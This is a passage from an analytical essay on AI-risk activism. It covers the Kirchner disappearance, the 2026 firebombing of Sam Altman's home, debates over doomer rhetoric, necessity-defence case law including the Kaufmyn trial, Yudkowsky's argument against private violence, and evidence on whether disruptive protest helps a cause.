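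Members called the police that Monday, but nothing came of it. They kept Kirchner away from the money and expelled him. Otherwise they tried to handle the matter privately, because he had accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done. They were still in touch with him on Thursday evening. Before dawn on Friday he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over one of the OpenAI blockades. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked, with his laptop and phone inside and his bicycle gone.

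Stop AI alerted the police again, warned security staff at the major AI companies and published a statement naming him, which Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes at length. The group disavowed his actions and said that he might be a danger to himself or others but that it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. It told employees to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo.

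People who called the police that day gave a more alarming account, saying Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". Either the callers had heard something that Stop AI's leaders had not, or people retelling the story had turned a fear about what he might do into a threat he had made.

Clamshell Alliance trainees had practised handing over a "provocateur" to the police, and Stop AI did this to Kirchner, who had helped to found the group. Doing so hurt the group's legal efforts, as members told SFGATE that a court had voided their subpoena for Altman because Kirchner missed the hearing where it was due to be discussed. In SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, Hall called this "a heavy blow". City Journal thinks the fringes of the anti-AI movement offer would-be assassins a moral rationale, but it still gave the group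 credit for going to the police. With hindsight, Stop AI could have warned the companies on Monday, when it first thought the police should know.

The group also tried to get him back. In a public message, also quoted by Techdirt, it asked him to tell his friends he was safe and said that, as far as it knew, he had done nothing irreversible. Hall spent weeks looking for him in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area, and other friends guessed that he was camping. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest. According to Goldman, he was still missing in April 2026. In July, a Hebrew-language article on the Israeli news site Ynet described his disappearance as unexplained (Kahan, 2026).

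### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco. It started a small fire on an outside gate and hurt no one. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, according to court documents. He allegedly told the guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". The police arrested him there.

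*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported that he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. Prosecutors say it also listed the names and addresses of AI executives. Its author wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Martin Luther King, by contrast, had asked protesters to show their sincerity by accepting suffering themselves.

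Moreno-Gama had little known contact with the AI risk groups. He joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. He attended no events and took part in no campaigns. One of his posts, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

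PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, the group's usual procedure after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed the deletions itself, which was wise because they would have looked like a cover-up if someone else had discovered them.

Several months before the attack, Moreno-Gama also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says that someone answered with a firm "yes" and that he never posted there again. Both groups had an interest in playing down their contact with him, but investigators can check their accounts against the platforms' records.

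### The charges

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law covers incendiary devices. They allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman (Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials (NTD, *Man Charged After Molotov Cocktail Attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Home*). In a separate case, San Francisco's district attorney charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson.

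His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges. Ward told reporters that the defendant had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). If so, he either changed his mind or said different things in public and in private.

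In June, police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have been helping the suspect. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) also reports that a housekeeper had found a gun in a room registered to him. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not yet asking for that. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

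A few days after the first attack, when Moreno-Gama was already in jail, a passenger in a passing vehicle appeared to fire a gun towards the same house. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* covers both incidents but gives no suspect or motive for the shooting. Without a known motive, the shooting can't count as evidence about people who fear AI, and Axios says there is no clear trend of AI-related violence.

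### What a moderator can do

Stop AI applied its rule correctly when it answered Moreno-Gama, but its answer ended the conversation. Someone who asks whether he may talk about violence could be nervous about the rules or thinking about violence. Sending him a private message to ask why he wanted to know would have taken little effort. It might well have achieved nothing, especially if he was becoming psychotic, and volunteers who run a chat forum aren't trained to judge who is dangerous.

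PauseAI's view of violence suggests that bans have a drawback. In its statement after the attack, it said that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. If that is right, a frightened person banned from a forum loses touch with some of the people best placed to talk him out of an attack, because they share his fear and he couldn't dismiss them as naive. But a group that lets someone go on hinting at violence may encourage others and will look complicit after an attack. A warning, which PauseAI gave Moreno-Gama, is a reasonable compromise if someone then keeps talking to the person warned.

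Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said something similar that week. He thought it unfair to blame the AI safety community, but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. He said preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". Publishing a code and condemning violence afterwards would not be enough to meet that standard.

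PauseAI has also changed how it explains its rule against violence. The protest code gives a strategic reason, that violence would undermine the group's message. In a later essay, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, the group calls attacks like those on Altman "morally wrong" and says it would reject personal attacks whether or not they helped its cause. A member who accepts the rule only because it works has no reason to keep it once he believes it has failed, so the moral reason is a better one to give someone like Kirchner, who apparently had come to think that nonviolence wasn't working.

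### The dispute over rhetoric

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, had publicly asked in December 2024 whether Stop AI was creating "the next Unabomber". She was referring to Ted Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three Americans in a campaign against modern technology. She argues in the Techdirt article and in an interview with Goldman that people who constantly hear that everyone is about to die will stop caring about ordinary limits, and that young, anxious followers looking for a purpose are the most likely to act. She doesn't accuse the groups of calling for violence.

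Some of her evidence reflects badly on Stop AI. Kirchner said on a podcast in 2024 that a criminal record didn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". The group described its blockades as attempts to slow down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". Guido Reichstadter, the other founder, wrote in a September 2024 post that if people treated the developers of advanced AI with precautions in proportion to the danger, many of them "would have a bullet put through their head". Reichstadter's own protests have been peaceful, but that post is hard to reconcile with a ban on joking about violence.

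Weiss-Blatt's case against PauseAI is weaker. She points to a documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive AI that is smarter than people, but concedes that Elmore has never advocated violence. She also blames Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though he has argued that violence would fail.

More powerful people made the same accusation after the attack on Altman's home. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Others pointed out that AI executives make similar predictions. Altman once said that if people get AI wrong, "it could be lights out for all of us". After the attack, he wrote that fear about AI was justified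 but that everyone should tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

Experts told Combs (2026), for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, that the industry can also make people desperate by presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive. This seems plausible, because people who believe that voting and protest can't change anything have less reason to limit themselves to those methods.

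Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, objects to treating all of AI's opponents alike. Extremists want to destroy technology by force, whereas PauseAI wants governments to regulate it, and he thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI. He advises officials and companies to engage with them. He says the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery that was upending their lives. But he distinguishes the groups by their aims, whereas Weiss-Blatt is concerned with what happens in the minds of a few followers, and a group that wants only a treaty can still frighten someone badly.

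### What evidence would settle it

Weiss-Blatt's claim and PauseAI's could both be true, because warnings of extinction might make more people desperate while the groups restrain most of those who join. Two cases are far too few to test either claim. Testing hers would require knowing what attackers had read, when they read it and whether they were already ill or violent. To test PauseAI's, researchers would need to compare its members with equally frightened people who never joined a group.

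Kirchner's case counts against PauseAI's argument because he wasn't isolated. He had a group, a cause and friends who told him to calm down, and he still seems to have given up on nonviolence, at least for a time. Those friends also raised the alarm, which nobody did for Moreno-Gama. Moreno-Gama had almost no contact with organised campaigners, as PauseAI would expect, but he had apparently absorbed the belief in imminent extinction, as Weiss-Blatt would expect. If medical evidence confirms that he was psychotic, his case will be weaker evidence for either theory. His dated messages could show whether he already had violent ideas when he joined PauseAI's server or developed them later.

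The history of the older movements is evidence against a strong version of Weiss-Blatt's argument. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change have predicted catastrophe for decades, and very few of their followers have attacked anyone, so the prediction alone is evidently not enough to cause violence. AI may differ because some activists expect catastrophe within a few years and because a handful of well-known executives are building the technology, which gives an angry person someone to blame. Attacking one of them would no more stop AI than attacking one person would have stopped global warming, but it is easier to believe that it would.

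Much of the disagreement is about whether the warnings are true. Weiss-Blatt thinks that talk of extinction is misleading, so she sees no benefit that could offset any violence it causes. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%. Someone who believes that can't reasonably keep quiet just because an unstable listener might misuse the information, but they can warn people without saying that extinction is certain or calling the engineers murderers. Stop AI's new leaders had begun to soften the group's message before Kirchner disappeared, and the argument over the wording of a demonstration suggests how much that change mattered to him.

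### Broken windows in Montreal

In September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Vandals also damaged the nearby building of an AI company. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police questioned a 25-year-old woman found nearby and released her without conditions. Wilkins presents the vandalism as a sign of anxiety about an AI doomsday and of what happens when politicians ignore people. The graffiti is weak evidence for this interpretation, since someone worried about jobs or electricity prices could equally have written it.

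Mila was also an odd target for anyone worried about extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, has done as much as any scientist to publicise that danger. If the vandals shared his fear, they attacked the wrong target, as the Earth Liberation Front did when it burned down the horticulture centre at the University of Washington.

The slogan has more in common with local campaigns against data centres, which are much larger than the AI risk groups and mostly concerned with other things, such as noise and higher power bills. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reports that nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, gathered in Virginia to voice fears about the buildings' environmental and social effects. Many of these residents would be satisfied if the developer built somewhere else. PauseAI would not be, because a model trained in the next county is just as dangerous.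 It would object even to a quiet, solar-powered data centre if a company used it to train the most advanced systems.

Local disputes have also led to threats and violence. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No data centers". Police shared no details of a suspect or motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. By September, residents were being arrested at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026).

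News reports often fail to distinguish between these cases. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, says that some activists believe they must stop an AI apocalypse by any means necessary, and gives the Indianapolis shooting as its first example. But the note left at Gibson's door did not mention an apocalypse. Counting such cases as violence by AI risk activists would make Weiss-Blatt's argument look better supported than it is.

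### Did the attacks change how people saw the groups?

The same article cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The questions were about AI rather than its opponents, so the results can't show whether PauseAI or Stop AI lost sympathy. Measuring that would require polling about the groups both before and after April 2026.

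The attack did affect the groups themselves. Elmore was on her way to Washington when the news broke, and she was asked about the attacker when she landed. She said her group was "really smeared" by the connection. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about the association, but she thought it made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

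Krishnan's remark shows that at least one White House official was willing to hold the wider community responsible. Kahan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American security agencies were increasingly concerned about militant opponents of AI. But Goldman mentions no legislator who cancelled a meeting with PauseAI. Recruitment doesn't seem to have suffered much either, since about 1,000 people came to PauseAI's rally that November, although more might have come without the attack.

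## Does the threat of catastrophe justify breaking the law?

People in all four fields have justified breaking the law in much the same way, by arguing that if a harm is vast enough, even a small chance of preventing it outweighs an ordinary crime. About eight billion people are alive, so an act that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, and a trespass looks trivial by comparison. The Plowshares activists weighed damaged nose cones against nuclear war in the same way, and climate activists weigh blocked roads against a hotter planet. In biosecurity the clearest example is Ron Fouchier, who threatened to break an export law to publish flu research he thought would protect the public.

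The multiplication is correct, but nobody can measure the change in risk it depends on. A blockade might lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, or raise it by as much if it makes people who warn about AI look foolish. If the two are equally likely, the expected gain is zero. The argument also sets no limit on the crime, because saving eight lives would outweigh breaking someone's jaw as well as breaking a lock. And anyone with a frightening enough forecast can use the argument, even if the forecast is poor.

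### What a defendant has to show

Judges have heard versions of this argument for decades, because protesters often plead necessity. The textbook example is a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin. The test varies from place to place, but defendants usually have to show that:

1. the harm was imminent;
2. they had no reasonable lawful alternative;
3. they could reasonably expect their act to prevent the harm directly;
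4. they did less harm than they were trying to prevent.

The size of the catastrophe matters mainly to the last condition, which is the easiest for a protester to meet. Hardly anyone doubts that a nuclear war would do more harm than cutting a fence. Protesters tend to fail on the other three, often before the jury can consider them, because a judge who finds too little evidence for any one condition can keep the whole defence from the jury.

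Even people in immediate trouble can struggle to meet the test for necessity. Torres (2022) describes the Californian case of a homeless man arrested in a liquor store on a very cold Christmas Eve. His public defender wanted to plead necessity, saying the man had been trying to get into jail because it was warmer than the street. The prosecutor cited CALCRIM 3403, the state's standard jury instruction on necessity, and argued that the defence was legally insufficient. The man was already exposed to the cold, whereas most campaigners against catastrophic risk are trying to prevent something years away.

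### The tax office in Tucson

The best-known American ruling against protesters who plead necessity concerned a foreign war. In December 1989 about thirty people protested American aid to the government of El Salvador by entering a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashing fake blood and obstructing the office's work. Three of them appealed their convictions because the trial judge had not let them argue necessity.

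In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions. It went beyond the facts of the case and ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the one they oppose. The judges reasoned that a policy Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as a legal harm. They added that obstructing a tax office would not stop the aid unless Congress responded, and that people who want Congress to act can always petition it lawfully instead.

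That last point is hard on anyone who thinks time is short, because a petition counts as an alternative even if it has almost no chance of succeeding before the disaster. But the judges had good reason to be strict. Otherwise, twelve jurors could overrule an elected legislature whenever they disliked its policy. Lord Reid had the same worry about the Wethersfield defendants.

*Schoon* applies less clearly to protests against AI companies. Congress voted for the aid to El Salvador, but it has never voted to build superhuman AI, only failed to forbid it. A person who blocks a laboratory is also closer to the supposed harm than a person who blocks a tax office. State courts, which hear most trespass cases, don't have to follow the ruling.

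Under the causal condition, a saboteur has a stronger claim to the necessity defence than the open, persuasive lawbreaker whom Rawls and King admired. Someone who disables a machine can at least claim to have stopped it, while someone who sits in a lobby needs other people to change their minds. The defence is also meant for people who had no time to persuade anyone, so it is a poor fit for civil disobedience, which is usually a way of persuading.

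### Trident and a power station chimney

The three women acquitted at Greenock had boarded a barge on Loch Goil that supported Britain's Trident submarines, and thrown computers and other equipment into the water. This was in June 1999. Ellen Moxley, Ulla Roder and Angie Zelter argued that Trident broke international law and that they had been trying to prevent a crime. The sheriff, Margaret Gimblett, accepted enough of this argument to direct the jury to acquit them, so the jury did not rule on it.

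Scottish prosecutors could not undo the acquittals, but the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, asked the High Court to rule on the legal questions for future cases. In March 2001 the court held that deploying Trident was not illegal and that international law gave private citizens no right to damage it. The court also held that a defence of necessity required an immediate danger of death or serious injury, and an act with a reasonable prospect of averting it. Submarines on routine patrol did not create such a danger.

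However, the Scottish judges saw no reason why the people in danger had to be near the scene. A defendant who acted to protect strangers on another continent could therefore, in principle, plead necessity if the danger to them was immediate.

Climate activists did better with an English jury. In October 2007 Greenpeace activists climbed the chimney of Kingsnorth, a coal-fired power station in Kent, and began painting a message to the prime minister, Gordon Brown. Cleaning it off cost about £30,000. The six defendants relied on a defence related to necessity, which allows someone to damage property to protect other property they believe is in immediate need of protection. The climate scientist James Hansen testified that the plant's emissions could drive up to 400 species to extinction. In September 2008 the jury acquitted all six.

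Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't know from the verdict how many of them accepted Hansen's estimate. But he could make one, because a power station emits a known amount of carbon dioxide and a scientist can assign it a share of the damage from global warming. Nobody can make a similar estimate for one afternoon of work at an AI company.

English judges have since left climate defendants with far fewer arguments. Before the 2026 trial of the two Just Stop Oil supporters who sprayed paint on the Oxford library, Judge Gledhill ruled out two other defences: that convicting them would be disproportionate to the damage, given their right to protest, and that they believed the owners would have consented. According to the group, he also suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, but that they might go to prison if a jury convicted them. Defendants who go to trial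 to explain themselves to jurors therefore take a risk. Jurors can still acquit when a judge has ruled out a defence, as they did with the doctors and nurses who cracked JP Morgan's windows.

### One protest, four states

The Valve Turners' cases are about as close as the law has come to a controlled experiment. On a single day in October 2016, the group took much the same action against pipelines in four American states, and the outcomes in court depended heavily on the judge.

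Judges in North Dakota and Montana refused to let Michael Foster and Leonard Higgins plead necessity, and juries convicted them. Only Foster went to prison. A Minnesota judge allowed the defence for Emily Johnston and Annette Klapstein, and prosecutors failed to get that decision reversed. But at the trial in October 2018, the judge acquitted the two women before they could present their case, because the prosecution had not proved that they damaged the pipeline.

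In Washington state, Ken Ward's first jury could not agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. In 2019 an appeals court threw out the conviction because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. According to a post on the blog How to Save the World, the state's supreme court declined to review this decision, and prosecutors then charged Ward a third time, knowing they would have to allow the defence. The blog also follows an activist called Donald, who was allowed to plead necessity partly because of these cases. He still lost and was sentenced to 60 days, most of which he could serve as community service.

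An earlier Washington jury came close to deciding the question. In 2014 five people, known as the Delta 5, blocked an oil train. Their jury heard all the evidence for necessity, but just before closing arguments the judge refused to let jurors consider it. The jury convicted the five of trespass and acquitted them of obstructing a train, and the foreman then hugged one of the defendants, according to The Stranger's *The Delta 5 Verdict Is In*. The hug suggests that at least one juror convicted with some reluctance.

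So the courts have not closed off necessity entirely, but none of the five Valve Turners won an acquittal because a jury accepted it.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI hoped a jury would consider the danger of AI itself. Guido Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" as he chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that he, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn readily admitted blocking the company's business. The group said its trial would be the first in which ordinary jurors were asked about the threat of extinction from AI.

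Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity and wanted Sam Altman to testify in support. A court had quashed the subpoena for Altman in December 2025, but the defence hoped to issue another. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence, and less if he didn't.

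In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Mishaan later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge over First Amendment concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026) reported that Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail and was expected to serve seven. She was apparently the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI, though Reichstadter had already been in jail awaiting trial.

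It is not clear whether Kaufmyn's jury was allowed to consider a necessity defense. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests they could consider that defense. But a journalist might describe any conviction that way. The San Francisco District Attorney's announcement, *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, does not mention necessity.

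The meaning of the verdict depends on whether the jurors were allowed to consider necessity. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict sent "a resounding message" to protesters who endanger the public. She has a point if the jurors weighed necessity and rejected it. If the judge kept it from them, they decided only whether Kaufmyn had sat in front of a door and refused to move, which she admitted, and Stop AI did not get the trial it had hoped for.

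She would have struggled to prove necessity even before the most generous judge. She believed extinction could come within one to three years, which is not soon by the standards of a court used to emergencies such as blizzards. The police had told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, so they had a lawful alternative. The offices were also closed that day, so the chain was unlikely to delay any dangerous research. Her best reply would be that a protest on the pavement would have attracted less attention. That is probably true, but she would be conceding that she was trying to persuade people, and *Schoon* shows how little the necessity defence helps those who break the law for that purpose.

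The political scientist Markus Holdo defends Kaufmyn on grounds other than necessity. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026), he argues that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt as well as a right to. He draws on Clarissa Hayward, who thinks disruptive protest forces people to confront injustices they would prefer not to know about. This argument suits Kaufmyn better than necessity does, since she said she wanted to "sound the alarm", and a warning can be worth giving even if it doesn't prevent the harm. But it justifies only as much disruption as it takes to make people listen, so it doesn't support bypassing the public and stopping AI by force.

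### Yudkowsky's case against private force

After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, several critics said that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone ought to approve of violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does believe AI would kill everyone, replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He thinks the critics should have asked whether violence would prevent extinction before asking whether it would be justified. A parent whose child has cancer doesn't need to decide how certain the diagnosis must be to justify killing puppies, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

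In much of the essay, Yudkowsky contrasts AI with climate change. If campaigners stop one coal plant, there is somewhat less carbon dioxide in the air and the world is slightly cooler a century later, so the benefit is roughly proportional to the effort. Yudkowsky thinks superhuman AI is different because a single system, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If someone shut down 5% of AI research, in his view, everyone would still die, slightly later. The delay would be less than 5% because the speed of research doesn't change in proportion to the number of researchers.

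He also thinks everyone involved is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips. He concludes that only a worldwide ban could work, and he wants an international treaty to gather the specialised chips into a limited number of supervised data centres.

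Yudkowsky admits that this means using force, since all law ultimately does, but he distinguishes lawful force from private violence. When a state works properly, lawful force comes from a short list of known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. He wants it to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Private violence can come from anyone, for reasons the victim cannot know in advance. Most people fear it more than a new law, and he thinks they are right to.

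This also explains his most notorious remark, in a 2023 article for TIME, that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant that governments which had agreed to a ban should be ready to enforce it against a country that defied it, after diplomacy had failed. Opponents have nonetheless quoted him as calling for people to bomb data centres. He thinks it was safer to state his position plainly, because wars have started when one side did not realise that the other would fight.

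His argument is a strong objection to Stop AI's hope that a small group could halt AI by barricading offices, since the work would move elsewhere. It does not rule out peaceful civil disobedience, because someone could accept it and still sit in a doorway to win support for a treaty.

### Where the argument is open to attack

Some readers answered that states can fail too. One commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. His example was Parliament's war against Charles I, which in his view drew its legitimacy from rules that the king was breaking. He added that governments are often capricious, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

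That is a fair point about governments, but it does little to justify a lone attacker. Altman had no rule he could have followed to keep his house safe. A better version of the objection is that governments may never agree to the treaty, or may fail to enforce it. Yudkowsky points to the success of efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky says one illegal data centre might be enough to end the world, so his ban would have to work much better than those efforts did.

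Force can be extremely dangerous even when it is lawful. Yudkowsky considers a scenario in which North Korea builds a secret data centre, other countries bomb it, and North Korea responds with nuclear weapons. He doesn't think North Korea would respond that way, and he would accept the risk. People who share his view of AI may agree with him.

Delay may also be worth more than he allows. Everyone dies "after slightly more time" only if nobody uses that time well, and governments could use it to negotiate a treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that superhuman AI is five years away and that governments have a 5% chance each year of agreeing to a ban that works. Their chance of doing so in time is about 23%. An extra month would add about a third of a percentage point, which would save some 26 million lives on average, and a defender of private force could cite that figure.

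The same attack can also affect the yearly chance of a ban. If an attack delayed the whole industry by a month but made politicians wary of the cause, so that the yearly chance of a ban fell from 5% to 4%, the chance of a ban within five years would fall by about four percentage points, roughly twelve times the gain from the month's delay. An attack on one executive would probably not gain even a month. Delay has value, but people who want it have even more reason to protect political support for a ban.

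The most serious gap in Yudkowsky's argument is moral. If violence is wrong because it wouldn't work, a reader who becomes convinced that it would work has been given no reason to refrain. Yudkowsky knows this. He says that his allies may well have morals, but that some people would find this unconvincing, and that futility is an answer for everyone. Arguing from futility makes sense with opponents, but it is risky with frightened supporters, who may be bad judges of what works. Another commenter noticed that the puppy analogy doesn't fit, because an attacker believes that an AI executive is one of the causes of the danger. He is more like someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer.

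Yudkowsky's own distinction suggests a better answer. If people are entitled to live under rules they can know and follow, then private violence wrongs its victims even when it succeeds, because it punishes them for breaking a rule that a stranger made up. This objection is much weaker against a sit-in like Kaufmyn's, which annoyed OpenAI but gave its employees no reason to fear for their safety at home.

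### Ten groups and one bad idea

Even people who care only about consequences have a reason to distrust their own calculations. When each member of a group can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the act decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it applies to sabotage as well as to revealing secrets.

Suppose ten groups are each considering the same act of sabotage. In truth it would do harm, with a value of −1, but none of them knows this. Each makes its own estimate, which is right on average but has a standard error of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. Each group acts if its estimate is above zero. To get there, it has to be too optimistic by more than one standard error, and the chance of that is about 16%. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.841 multiplied by itself ten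 times, or about 18%. So the chance that at least one group goes ahead is:

1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Every group is careful and unbiased and would probably make the right decision alone, yet the sabotage happens about 82% of the time. With five groups the figure would be 58%, so the problem gets worse as a movement grows.

The calculation assumes that the groups' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they read the same essays and talk to the same people. If their errors were perfectly correlated, they would all reach the same estimate, and the chance that anyone acted would fall back to 16%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 54%. But the average number of groups that act stays at about 1.6 whatever the correlation, so mistakes happen on fewer occasions and are more likely to involve several groups at once. Correlated errors also make agreement among allies weak evidence that they are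 right. A group would get a better check on its plans from people who don't share its assumptions.

One remedy is for the groups to decide together. If they shared their independent estimates and acted only when at least six of the ten were positive, the harmful act would go ahead about 0.2% of the time. They would still approve a good act, with a value of +1, almost 99% of the time. The Extinction Rebellion members who stopped the train at Canning Town had something like this information, since they knew that most of their fellow activists opposed the plan, but they went ahead anyway.

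AI companies can face the same problem. If ten could build a dangerous system and nine decided not to, the most optimistic one could still build it. Activists who worry about this are in an awkward position if they reject the same reasoning about their own plans.

How much this should restrain a protester depends on whether one group can do the damage alone and whether anyone can repair it. Someone who publishes a method for making a virus more dangerous can't take it back, and an attack on an executive could discredit people who had no part in it. A sit-in is much less risky because it is easier to undo. At OpenAI, for example, police reopened the chained doors by cutting the chain.

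## Does disruptive protest help or harm a cause?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against violence is partly empirical. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that, according to the statistics, movements with nonviolent doctrines achieve their goals more often, while factions that "throw away all their morals" lose public sympathy and fail. He gives no figures. Researchers have published plenty, but many cover lawful marches or armed uprisings rather than disruptive protests such as chaining an office door.

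People who argue about whether disruption works also tend to have different results in mind. A protest can affect:

1. attention, or how much people hear about the group and its issue;
2. support for the cause, such as a ban on new oil licences;
3. support for the group itself, or for its allies;
4. policy, or what governments and companies do next.

### Famous and disliked

Just Stop Oil attracted a great deal of attention but was unpopular. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) combined three years of British newspaper coverage with opinion polls. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion's Big One drew crowds at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil still overshadowed it in the papers that month. Much of the coverage was abusive, and the word "eco-zealots" appeared with the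 group's name in 1,353 articles over two years.

In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 (7%) could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Another survey that year found that 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, while 82% thought climate change was an important issue. Concern about the climate barely changed during the campaign, so people seem to have disliked the protesters without turning against the cause.

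The evidence on oil licences is less clear. Newspaper articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, just after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. But the Conservative government was promoting new licences that summer, which would have made news anyway. Support for a ban on new licences fell between May and July, mainly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by February 2025.

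Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall to the government's arguments about energy security, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. They are probably right, but ministers were also calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The group may have harmed its cause slightly and temporarily by giving opponents an unpopular name to attach to the cause. The researchers say nobody can know whether any party's policy would have been different without the campaign.

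### What people say after reading about a protest

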